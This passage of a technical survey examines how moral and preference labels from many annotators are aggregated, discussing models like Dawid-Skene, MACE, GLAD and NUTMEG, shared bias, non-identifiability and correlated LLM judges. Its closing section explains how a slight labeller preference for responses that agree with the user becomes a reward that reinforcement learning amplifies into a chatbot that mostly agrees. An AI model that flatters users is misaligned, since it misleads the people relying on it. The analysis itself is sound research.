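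Hovy and colleagues tested the scores on three language tasks for which experts had written answer keys. The scores correlated at about 0.9 with labellers' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a score based on how often each person agreed with the others. The improvement in the final labels was smaller. MACE labelled 93% of items correctly in one task, 94% in another and 99% in the third, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for majority voting. The version with the best trust scores started from assumptions about how labellers behave, and it did worse than the plain version when most simulated labellers were careless.

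MACE has no category for a sincere dissenter. In a group that mostly finds eating meat acceptable, a labeller who thinks it is wrong and says so gets a lower trust estimate.

GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed for labelling images, adds the difficulty of each item. The probability of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the labeller's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the item is. A person with $\alpha = 1$ is right 88% of the time when $\beta = 2$ and 55% of the time when $\beta = 0.2$. A negative $\alpha$ describes someone who can tell the two labels apart but consistently swaps them, perhaps after misreading the instructions. GLAD then reverses that person's answers.

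In a simulation in which half of the images were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting. Whitehill and colleagues built differences in difficulty into the simulation, which favoured GLAD. On 160 real photographs, labelled as showing either smiles of enjoyment or social smiles, GLAD agreed with the experts on 78% and majority voting agreed with them on 72%. An easiness score is more ambiguous for moral labels, because a scenario on which thoughtful people split evenly looks as difficult as one with confusing wording.

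Weighting labellers does not always help. Bonald and Combes compared majority voting with several weighting methods on six real datasets that had answer keys, and found clear gains on only two. On the largest dataset, their own method cut the error rate from 14% to 3%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, majority voting had an error rate of 10%, compared with 38% for their method and 16% for ten rounds of EM. MACE reached 93% accuracy on the same dataset, after Hovy and colleagues fitted it from 100 random starting points and kept the best fit. How a team fits a model may therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

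### Whether moral labels meet the conditions

#### At least three informative labellers

Two informative labellers, meaning people whose answers depend on the correct label, are generally not enough to estimate each one's accuracy. For example, an agreement score of 0.16 fits a pair who are right 90% and 60% of the time, or a pair who are each right 70% of the time. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, explain why three informative labellers are enough if their errors are independent and someone specifies which way round the labels go, even if each person's accuracy differs between the two labels. Two can be enough if the scenarios fall into two groups with different shares of wrong acts and the labellers have the same error rates in both.

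Moral datasets often have enough labellers but too little overlap in what they label. Ren and colleagues counted 23 labellers in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, more than the 13 that Hoover and colleagues describe, and found that they form separate clusters, some of which have no tweets in common. If one cluster had harder tweets, its members would look less reliable, and without shared tweets nobody could tell whether the labellers or the tweets were the cause. The mirror-image problem also arises separately in each cluster. The news corpus has about 73,000 labels for 55,000 passages, so most passages have only one label and no second label to compare it with.

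Planning who labels which items can solve this. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) show in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that nobody has to label everything. They recommend assigning items so that every pair of labellers shares some, which ensures that everyone overlaps with whoever turns out to be most accurate.

#### Independent errors

Moral data are least likely to meet this condition, because people with similar backgrounds can make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Cleo are still right only 60% of the time, but a shared prejudice makes them agree on 680 scenarios instead of 520. Their agreement score rises to 0.36. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 80% each and Ana's at 63%, although nobody's accuracy has changed, because it counts the agreement caused by prejudice as evidence of accuracy.

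#### Better than chance

Whether labellers do better than chance depends on what they are asked to label. Most people will easily beat chance when reporting the norms of their own community. When the question is what is morally right, nobody can check whether they do. It is plausible that labellers beat chance on cruelty and theft, but most labellers in many past societies would probably not have done so on slavery.

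The condition can also hold overall but fail on one topic. Labellers might be right about 950 scenarios and wrong about 50 others, all on the treatment of animals. They would still be far better than chance on average. Because the model has a single error table for each person, it would treat their shared wrong answers about animals as almost certainly correct.

### Reliability in moral-foundation data

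*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) used a version of the Dawid-Skene model to compare language models with people at tagging moral foundations. The researchers combined more than 250,000 human labels, about 190,000 on tweets and Reddit comments and the rest on news passages. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick tagged the same texts, and the researchers added each to the fit as one more labeller. They also weakly assumed that labellers beat chance, which for a yes-or-no tag amounts to starting everyone at 80% accuracy and giving this starting point the weight of two and a half labels.

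By this standard, the language models typically ranked in the top quarter of labellers. On average, people missed 52.7% of the moral values in the texts, and the models missed 19.4%. But the models more often tagged a value that was absent, 16.1% of the time compared with 10.1% for people. They had no similar lead in telling whether a tweet or Reddit comment expressed any moral value. On Reddit comments, their balanced accuracy at this was 62% to 74%, and the human average was 75%. On news passages, the three models scored 85% to 95% and people averaged 63%, but Skorski and Landowska consider this measure unreliable there because the news labels record only the values that people found.

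People could miss half of the values even though the standard comes mainly from their own labels, because the fitted answer can differ from the majority label. If labellers rarely tag a value by mistake but often overlook it, one tag can count for more than two omissions.

The language model, Claude, also influences the labels it is scored against. Among Reddit comments, the average person missed 42% of those expressing care and wrongly tagged 5% of the others. Claude missed 5% and wrongly tagged 15%. Suppose that a fifth of comments express care, and that one of three human labellers tags a particular comment. With these error rates, the human answers alone make it 35% likely that the comment expresses care. If Claude tags it too, the probability rises to 77%, and if Claude does not, it falls to 3%. Claude's answer therefore largely decides the label. This is legitimate if Claude's error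 rates are right, but those rates are estimated in the same fit as the labels.

Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to review posts where the models had tagged much more moral content than people had. The expert agreed with the models in most cases. One post asked whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", and said that France had done little to support earlier uprisings. No labeller found moral language in it, while Claude tagged care, fairness and authority. Claude explained that the word "dictator" implies concern for people who need protection. A strict reader could call this speculation, and the corpus guidelines told labellers to avoid unfounded speculation about what an author meant. Labellers may have left out some of the values they seemed to miss because they applied this stricter standard. The expert also reviewed only posts where the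 models had tagged more, so the check could not show how often the models missed something.

In a 2025 conference talk, *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, Ren criticised majority voting for treating labellers as equally reliable and independent. Ren proposed adding information about labellers and topics to a text classifier. One design estimates each labeller's bias towards particular tags, and the other estimates a full table of each labeller's errors, measured against an unobserved correct label. The published abstract gives no results.

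In their full 2026 paper, Ren and colleagues no longer treat the differences as errors. A simpler version of their classifier for individual labels learns only three numbers per labeller, which represent how readily that person tags a virtue, a vice or neither. This raised its average score from 62.6 to 66.8 out of 100. Counting how often each person used each tag worked about as well as learning the numbers. Much of what looks like personal bias may therefore be a higher or lower threshold for applying a tag.

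These tendencies also varied by topic. Two labellers who saw similar tweets both favoured "harm" over "care", but on fairness one tended to leave tweets untagged and the other tended to tag them. A single trust score would hide this difference. The classifiers that best predicted individual labellers were worse at predicting the combined label. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to the method of combining predictions, which requires the classifier to predict how labellers would have tagged tweets unlike any they saw.

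In Skorski and Landowska's study, a reliable labeller is one whose answers match the hidden label that best explains everyone's answers. That hidden label is a refined consensus, so matching it shows accuracy only if the labellers' shared view is the one to be learned. Consider a vegetarian who labels 1,000 scenarios, 200 of them about eating meat, and reports her own view correctly 95% of the time. Her view matches the consensus on the other 800 scenarios and opposes it on the 200 about meat, so her estimated accuracy is about 77%. This lower estimate also reduces the influence of her answers about lying. Each one shifts the odds by a factor of about 3, although her 95% accuracy on subjects other than meat would justify a factor of 19. If most of the labellers were vegetarians, she would score 95% and the meat-eaters 77%, even if nobody's answers changed.

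## Telling disagreement from error

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement give a lower score to anyone who departs from the consensus, including a vegetarian who answers sincerely. Avoiding this requires a way to separate mistakes from perspective disagreement, the stable differences that come from people's views. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* makes this distinction by task, classing disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal if the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. But people also misclick on tasks that draw on their moral beliefs, so a developer has to distinguish mistakes from perspective disagreement in individual labels, not just between tasks.

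### The argument for keeping disagreement

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, and not only because it can make models more accurate. The case for keeping it runs as follows:

1. Labellers differ in stable ways, not at random.
2. The differences track their moral views.
3. Combining the labels into one verdict removes those views from the data.
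4. A model meant for people with different values should therefore learn from the separate labels.

Xu and colleagues want developers to publish every labeller's answers and to recruit labellers who reflect the population the model will serve. Where only one decision is possible, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a majority ruling and record the dissents.

There is good evidence that many differences between labellers are stable. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that labellers in a language task stood by 89% of their own reasons when they judged them again at least a month later. Dropping the labels whose reasons they rejected raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, so mistakes explained some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The sentence pairs came from a set on which earlier labellers had disagreed, so a typical dataset would probably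 have less disagreement left once mistakes were removed.

It is harder to show that the differences reflect moral views. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two sets of preference pairs for which several people had compared the same responses. People disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one set and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these pairs and concluded that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Some pairs did raise a moral question. In one, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejected the idea while the other listed methods. But most of the causes were matters of taste, and none of the paper's ten categories of causes covers careless labelling, so if someone chose at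 random between a long and a short answer, the result would look like a disagreement about length.

Ren and colleagues come closer to capturing moral views with a classifier that predicts how each labeller will tag moral tweets. A language model turns each tweet into 256 numbers. Each labeller has a separate set of weights, which converts those numbers into probabilities that this person will tag a virtue, a vice or neither, so the classifier can predict different tags for the same tweet. Its average score for predicting virtue and vice tags was higher than that of a classifier that ignores who is labelling, by about 20 points out of 100 for authority, 19 for purity, 11 for loyalty, 10 for care and 7 for fairness.

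Ren and colleagues connect this pattern to earlier research, which found that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse the other three values. However, loyalty gained hardly more than care, and labellers may be less sure what counts as "purity". Ren and colleagues had no information about the labellers' politics or values, so they could not check whether the learned differences reflect moral views or labelling habits.

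Part of the disagreement comes from the texts. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) measured how well linguistic features predict disagreement about the values in a text. The features explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement across tweets, 10% across Reddit comments and 3% across a set of short arguments. Complexity mattered most in all three. In the tweets and Reddit comments, irony went with more disagreement and storytelling with less. The unexplained variation includes random slips and the effects of any text features the researchers did not measure, so it is not necessarily moral disagreement.

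A direct test needs information about the labellers' values that does not come from their labels. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) describes a study in which 4,309 people in 21 countries labelled how offensive texts were and then answered a 36-item questionnaire about their moral priorities. Half received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest relied on their own. Researchers can use such data to check whether people who care more about avoiding harm also find more texts offensive, and whether the difference persists when everyone works from the same definition.

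The easiest claim to defend is that combining labels destroys information. Suppose three in ten labellers call eating meat wrong, and three in ten call wearing leather wrong. Majority labels record both acts as acceptable. Vote shares preserve the two 30% figures, but they don't show whether the same people object to both. If the same people did, that would suggest they share a view about animals.

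The majority label also represents some labellers much worse than others. On the tweets, Falk and Lapesa found that it matched individual labellers with scores from 0.49 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. In preference data, Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one response about as strongly when labellers are divided as when they agree, even if training includes every individual answer. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at distinguishing pairs of responses that divided labellers from pairs they agreed on.

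Keeping vote shares does not necessarily help the labellers whom the majority represents worst. Falk and Lapesa trained the same language model on majority labels and on vote shares, then looked at the 20% of labellers whose answers it predicted worst. Using vote shares raised the score for this group from 0.540 to 0.547 on tweets but lowered it from 0.665 to 0.620 on Reddit comments.

### Why keeping every label also keeps the noise

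Some dissenting labels reflect carelessness rather than disagreement. Suppose everyone thinks it acceptable to return a lost wallet, but each labeller picks "acceptable" or "wrong" at random on one scenario in ten. About 5% of labellers will then mark returning the wallet as "wrong", and a model trained on all the labels will wrongly learn that one person in twenty objects to it.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) makes the same point about emotion labels, where raw disagreement overstates how ambiguous the texts are. It estimates how often each labeller's answers are noise and corrects the recorded shares for it. At the rate of random clicks in the wallet example, if 20% of people really objected, the recorded share would be 23%, so the distortion is largest where people actually agree.

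For moral labels, the noise audit by Mokhberian and colleagues gives the reply some support, but the evidence is weaker because the test data were filtered and the audit may delete sincere minority views.

The timing of disagreement can help identify carelessness. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines labels on political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators disagreed most often over whether a text was negative or neutral. The paper treats this as real ambiguity, because criticism in Setswana political speech is often indirect. In later batches, agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 to as low as 0.60 and disagreement rose across all pairs of labels, which the paper interprets as inattentive labelling. This check would not identify someone who was careless from the start, because their pattern would not change.

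The reply counts against keeping every label, but not against keeping disagreement. Xu and colleagues themselves exclude misclicks and misread instructions from the variation they want to preserve, and they acknowledge that telling such errors from disagreement is still hard in practice.

### Splitting a label into its sources

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from psychological testing, which treats an answer as a true value plus several kinds of error. Take the man who reads his partner's messages while she sleeps. A label on this scenario can depend on four things:

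- **Item difficulty** ($\beta_j$): the scenario doesn't mention whether she lets him use her phone, so everyone finds it hard to judge.
- **Labeller tendency** ($\rho_i$): one labeller is quicker than the others to call any act wrong.
- **Passing circumstance** ($\sigma_{ijt}$): a labeller is tired at the end of a session.
- **Fit between labeller and item** ($\delta_{ij}$): a labeller thinks partners owe each other no privacy, although she agrees with the others about most things.

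If $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation of scenario $j$, then labeller $i$ is trying to report $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, and the other three terms affect how closely the label matches it. In a task where each item has one true answer, $\delta_{ij}$ is zero for everyone.

If each person labels a scenario only once, no analysis can separate $\delta_{ij}$ from $\sigma_{ijt}$ for a single label. The labeller who rejects privacy between partners and the one who was tired both recorded "acceptable". Asking them again helps, because the first will probably give the same answer, while the second may no longer be tired.

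Chew and colleagues also offer a diagnostic for whether a task has one truth or several. It requires labellers to give reasons and then judge whether everyone's reasons make sense. The log-odds that judge $k$ accepts the label and reason that labeller $i$ gave for item $j$ are

$$\alpha + a_i + b_k + c_j + d_{ik},$$

where $a_i$ depends on the labeller, $b_k$ on how readily the judge accepts reasons, $c_j$ on the item and $d_{ik}$ on the particular pair of people. If there is one truth, acceptance should vary mostly between items, because some items confuse everyone. If there are several, it should vary more between people, and certain pairs should regularly accept each other's reasoning.

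They tested the diagnostic on the four labellers in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' language task, not on moral labels.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that several truths describe this task better than one, but their numbers don't clearly support this. In their ideal profile for several truths, the labeller and pair variances are far above the item variance, but here both are far below it. The large judge variance shows that some people accept more reasons than others, which could happen even if every item had one right answer. The pairs also include people judging their own reasons, so part of the pair variance could come from a tendency to approve one's own work. Four people are also too few to estimate precisely how much people vary.

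Another of their results supports the idea that people mean their minority answers. On ambiguous items, the odds that people departed from the consensus were nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that they later rejected their own label were about a third lower. The researchers used the labels themselves to decide which items were ambiguous, so the ninefold difference is partly a result of that definition.

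Even a clear pattern of pairs would not prove that people hold different values, since two people may agree because they had the same training or use the same shortcut. Chew and colleagues call the diagnostic "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation. Applying it to moral labels would require written reasons and many people judging the same scenarios, which few moral datasets have.

### One correct label per group

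Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, adapt MACE, the model of careless labellers. Their model, also called NUTMEG, allows each group of labellers its own correct label. If labeller $j$ belongs to group $k$, the probability that she gives answer $a$ to item $i$ is

$$P(A_{ij}=a) = \theta_j\,[T_{ik}=a] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a).$$

Here $T_{ik}$ is the group's correct label, and the bracket equals 1 if $a$ matches it and 0 otherwise. The number $\theta_j$ is the share of items she labels carefully, and $\xi_j$ describes how she labels the rest. The fitting procedure estimates the groups' labels and everyone's carefulness together.

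The vegetarian described earlier reports her own view correctly 95% of the time but matches a meat-eating consensus on only 77% of scenarios. If the groups are vegetarians and meat-eaters, NUTMEG can compare her with other vegetarians, so her answers about meat no longer count against her.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels. They created 150 labellers, about 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. The share of items on which the groups held opposite views ranged from none to all, and the average rate of careless answers ranged from 0 to 25%. Across these runs, NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each labeller was had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

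NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's correct labels, but was less accurate for the minority than for the majority. With five labellers per item, about a third of the items had no minority labeller, so the model had to infer the group's label from other items. Small groups need many more labels. In a second simulation, a minority of 30% needed five labels per item for 92% accuracy, while a minority of 10% needed more than 15.

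The simulated labellers behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, which favoured it over the other methods. On real data, Ivey and colleagues grouped labellers by gender, age, race or education, and tested how well classifiers predicted each group's mix of answers. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than those trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every individual answer. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, which Ivey and colleagues interpret as a sign that answers did not vary systematically between these groups.

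To use NUTMEG, someone has to know the right groups, and age or education may not be the division that matters. If NUTMEG groups the vegetarian with other women in their thirties, most of whom eat meat, it again treats her answers about meat as careless. Ivey and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers could instead group people by how they label.

NUTMEG also requires treating a group's sincere view as correct. It can detect a careless member of a group, but if all the careful members share a prejudice, it records that prejudice as the group's correct label. This suits a developer who wants to know what each group thinks, but it doesn't help one who wants to learn moral facts.

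### The best score a model could reach

Disagreement limits how well any model can predict labels. Suppose a community splits 55 to 45 on a Reddit post, and a majority vote of eleven members decides the label. The smaller side wins about 37% of such votes by chance. Even a predictor that knew the exact split would choose the larger side, so it would get the label wrong in those cases.

Lourie and colleagues estimate the score of this ideal predictor without knowing the division on any post:

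1. Treat the votes on each post as random draws from the community's real division $p_i$.
2. Use the whole dataset to estimate how common different divisions are. They describe these with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter $\alpha_j$ for each verdict.
3. Combine this distribution with the votes on each post to find the plausible divisions for that post.
4. Calculate the ideal predictor's score for each plausible division and take the average, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

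After the third step, the average estimate of verdict $j$'s support on post $i$ is

$$\frac{Y_{ij} + \alpha_j}{N_i + \sum_k \alpha_k},$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the number of votes for the verdict and $N_i$ is the total. The parameters act like extra votes, so a small unanimous vote doesn't count as proof of unanimity. In one post, the author closed the door on a salesperson, and all seven voters sided with the author. If there were two verdicts and each parameter were 1, the estimated support would be 8/9, or 89%.

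In simulations with known divisions, the estimates were within about 3% of the correct score. On the real data, Lourie and colleagues obtained these results, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Task | Best model tested | People | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among five verdicts on a post | 0.305 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Choosing the less ethical of two actions | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

Disagreement among voters therefore explains why no model could score 1, but not why the models did so badly on the posts. The gap was much smaller for pairs of actions, which is consistent with complex stories causing much of the difficulty.

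The limit concerns recorded votes, so mistakes lower it just as sincere division does. A unanimous community in which 30% of voters misread the post would have the same limit as one that really divides 70 to 30. Some of the apparent division on Reddit also arose because the software that extracted verdicts from comments occasionally picked the wrong one. The limit applies only to a predictor that doesn't know who is voting. A model that does, like the one for moral tweets, could predict individual votes better.

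### When one labeller in ten always dissents about animals

Suppose ten people label 1,000 scenarios, 50 of them about animals, and on every animal scenario nine people agree and one dissents. Random slips at a 10% rate would often produce a nine-to-one vote too, but the dissenter would vary between scenarios. If the same woman dissents all 50 times, chance is not a serious explanation, since someone with a 10% flip rate would do this with probability $10^{-50}$.

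The next check is the direction of her answers. Suppose the others call 30 of the acts acceptable, such as eating pork, and 20 wrong, such as kicking a dog. Someone who thinks animals matter more than the others do would disagree with them on many of the 30 and agree on the 20. If she disagrees on all 50, she has called it wrong to eat pork and acceptable to kick a dog. Hardly anyone holds both views, so she more likely confused the two buttons for that batch.

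If she dissents only on the 30, she may still be following a habit, such as clicking "wrong" whenever a text mentions an animal. Several checks could help to decide:

| Check | Evidence of error | Evidence of a view |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again a month later, with the buttons swapped | Her answers change | Her answers stay the same |
| Add scenarios in which animals benefit, such as taking a cat to the vet | She still clicks "wrong" | She clicks "acceptable" |
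| Ask for her reasons and show her the others' reasons | She realises that she misread the scenario | She keeps her answer, and her reason also fits her other answers |
| Ask about her values in a separate questionnaire | She shows no special concern for animals | She shows strong concern for animals |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A person who misunderstood the instructions may misunderstand them again a month later, and people can invent reasons for answers they gave without thinking. The evidence is much stronger if her answers also follow how badly each act harms the animal, because neither a reversed button nor a habit of clicking "wrong" would produce that pattern.

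NUTMEG could not replace these checks. If it put her in a group with the other nine, it would treat her dissent as carelessness. If it put her in a group of her own, it would have no one else's answers to compare with hers, so it could accept every label she gave as correct for that group. The developer would need to find more people who share her view, or ask her the same questions again, to separate that view from her mistakes.

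Showing that she means her answers doesn't show that her labels are correct, because correctness depends on the target. "Wrong" is probably a mistaken label for eating pork if the target is her country's norms, but if the target is a moral fact, she could be right and the other nine wrong.

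## Errors that most labellers share

A shared bias is an error that many labellers make in the same direction on the same kind of case. For example, when one labeller in ten disagrees with the rest on every scenario about animals, the other nine may be mistaken. Collecting more labels removes most random errors but not a shared bias.

Let $e_c$ be the probability that a labeller records the opposite of the target on a case of kind $c$. Suppose $e_c$ is 70% for scenarios about animals. Even if five labellers answer without consulting one another, their majority is wrong with probability

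$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

More labellers make this worse. The majority errs 92% of the time with eleven labellers and almost always with 101.

Voting still helps when the lean is weaker. If $e_c$ is 40%, a majority vote among five labellers is wrong 32% of the time, and a majority vote among eleven is wrong 25% of the time. But adding more voters doesn't remove the distortion in the vote shares.

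### Why the labels alone cannot reveal a shared bias

Suppose ten free people in a slaveholding society give moral labels to 1,000 scenarios, 50 of which are about owning or selling human beings. On those 50, nine labellers always answer "acceptable", and the tenth, an abolitionist, always answers "wrong". On the other 950, each of the ten is right 90% of the time.

| On the 50 slavery scenarios | If "acceptable" is correct | If "wrong" is correct |
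|---|---|---|
| The nine | always right | always mistaken |
| The abolitionist | always mistaken | always right |
| Recorded labels | nine "acceptable", one "wrong" | nine "acceptable", one "wrong" |

The data are identical in both columns, so no analysis of the data can show which column is true. The same argument works for any dataset:

1. Let $P(\ell \mid x)$ be the probability that the labellers together give the answers $\ell$ to scenario $x$. Unlimited data would reveal $P$ exactly, and nothing more.
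2. Choose any assignment $T$ of correct labels to scenarios. Suppose that the labellers behave according to $P$, and count every answer that differs from $T(x)$ as an error.
3. The recorded labels then follow $P$ whichever $T$ we chose.
4. A method that sees only the scenarios and their labels therefore gives the same output for every $T$, apart from any randomness in the method itself.
5. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ differ on a share $d$ of the scenarios, every two-way label the method outputs for those scenarios is mistaken under one of them. Its two error rates add up to at least $d$, so one of them is at least $d/2$.

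The target is therefore not identifiable from the labels unless someone restricts how labellers can err. The Dawid-Skene model does this by assuming that labellers err independently and giving each one a single error table. In the slaveholding society, it would estimate the nine's accuracy at about 90.5% and the abolitionist's at about 85.5%. If slavery is wrong, the nine are actually about 85.5% accurate and the abolitionist about 90.5%. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the model would give odds of about 100 million to one in favour of labelling a slavery scenario "acceptable".

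The 450 majority labels about slavery are correct if the target is the norms of free people in that society, but almost certainly mistaken if the target is the result of a fair procedure that includes enslaved people. Recruiting enslaved people as labellers would have changed the data, but no one could tell from the original labels that enslaved people were missing.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the same problem for numerical labels. If the target is $f$ and labeller $j$ makes the error $e_j$, the recorded label is $g_j = f + e_j$. Adding any amount $h$ to the target and subtracting it from every error leaves all the labels unchanged:

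$$(f + h) + (e_j - h) = g_j.$$

Suppose two people rate how wrong an act is on a scale from 0 to 10 and answer 2 and 3. The target could be 2.5, with errors of −0.5 and 0.5, or 9, with errors of −7 and −6. We can tell from the labels that the errors differ by 1, but not how large their common part is. Li and Cai also construct two cases with identical data where a model should rely more on one labeller in the first and more on the other in the second.

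Some methods add an assumption about which errors are plausible. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar cases have similar error rates, because rates that vary freely from case to case are not identifiable. The method trains a classifier on the noisy labels, then learns the error rates from the examples that the classifier marks as reliable. This worked on photographs of clothing and food. But the slavery scenarios resemble one another and nearly all their labels agree, so the classifier would probably mark "acceptable" as reliable for all of them.

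### Nine models, about two independent votes

Developers who use language models as labellers often combine several, hoping that the models will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models labelled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority vote of 100 people.

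If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of $k$ models is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Even unanimous answers were sometimes wrong (29 of 319). Weighting the models by accuracy or using the Dawid-Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers.

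These are not moral labels, and "wrong" here means different from most people's answer. People disagreed strongly on a third of the pairs, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a defensible minority reading. The test also misses any mistake that the models share with most people, which would be the most serious kind in moral data. People's errors were correlated too, though less than the models'.

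### Aggregation methods that allow for dependence

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid counting the same error several times. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each score as a mixture of a response's true quality and hidden factors that sway several labellers at once, such as a taste for long answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate how the labellers' scores vary together, and invert the resulting covariance matrix.
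2. Write the inverse as $S - L$, where $S$ has few non-zero entries and records direct links between particular labellers, and $L$ records the influence of a small number of hidden factors.
3. Extract the hidden factors from $L$.
4. Decide which factor is quality, and weight the labellers by how strongly their scores reflect it.

CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% on 12 public benchmarks. By default, the last step of its version for continuous scores identifies quality as the factor that explains the most shared variation. This is reasonable if quality affects the scores more than any common bias does. In the slaveholding society, the strongest shared factor might be how well an act fits local custom, and CARE would then mistake that for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default may fail, but this requires trusting those ratings.

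Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, let pairs of labellers affect the result as well as individuals. If $J_j$ is 1 when labeller $j$ answers "wrong" and 0 otherwise, the log-odds that "wrong" is correct are

$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k.$$

Suppose two models usually make the same mistakes. If each answer of "wrong" adds 1.5 on its own and $b_{jk}$ is −1.2, the two answers together add 1.8 instead of 3.

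Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that methods that assume labellers are independent can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many labellers vote, even when every labeller beats chance. In their example, the error rate of the best rule that accounts for dependence approaches zero as more labellers vote. Their method also did better than the older ones on three real tasks, including spotting toxic text. But the best rule in the proof requires knowing how people vote under each correct label. A model fitted to votes alone still has a mirror-image solution, as the Dawid-Skene model does.

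### How other people's verdicts change moral judgements

People can also come to share errors by seeing one another's answers. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,159 participants and 135 dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole". Each participant judged two dilemmas and stated their confidence. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone answered again afterwards.

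Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident. This happened to 5.3% of judgements in the control group and 15.9% among participants who saw how divided Reddit users were. The figure was 27.3% for participants who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Among judgements that did not start at full confidence, the share in which participants became more confident also rose, from 8.6% to about 26%.

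Participants saw no arguments and learned no new facts about the dilemmas. Chen and colleagues stress that the results do not show whether the revised judgements were better. A person who learns that most others disagree may reconsider and notice a mistake, or may just conform.

If labellers in the minority give way more often than those in the majority, for whatever reason, the recorded votes agree more than people's separate judgements did, and an aggregation method may treat the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. Reddit commenters can usually read earlier verdicts before adding their own. Chen and colleagues avoided Reddit's vote totals, partly because voters who follow earlier votes skew the totals towards the majority. A team can prevent this influence by collecting every answer before showing labellers anyone else's, but that doesn't remove prejudices they already hold.

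### How a shared preference becomes part of the reward

In preference pairs, a shared bias may be a fixed liking for some feature of a response. Let $r$ be a response's quality according to the target, and let $A$ be 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. If labellers give agreement an extra $b$, they choose response 1 over response 2 with probability

$$\sigma\big((r_1 + bA_1) - (r_2 + bA_2)\big).$$

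A reward model trained on these choices learns $r + bA$. Unbiased labellers would make the same choices if agreement really made a response better by $b$, so the reward model cannot separate the bias from quality.

Training can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the model. Suppose two responses are equally good and labellers choose the one that agrees with the user 53% of the time. The learned reward is then higher for the agreeing response by $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of this gap more precise. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the agreeing response by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 3.3. If training reached its optimum, a chatbot that began by giving the two responses equally often would give the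 agreeing one 77% of the time.

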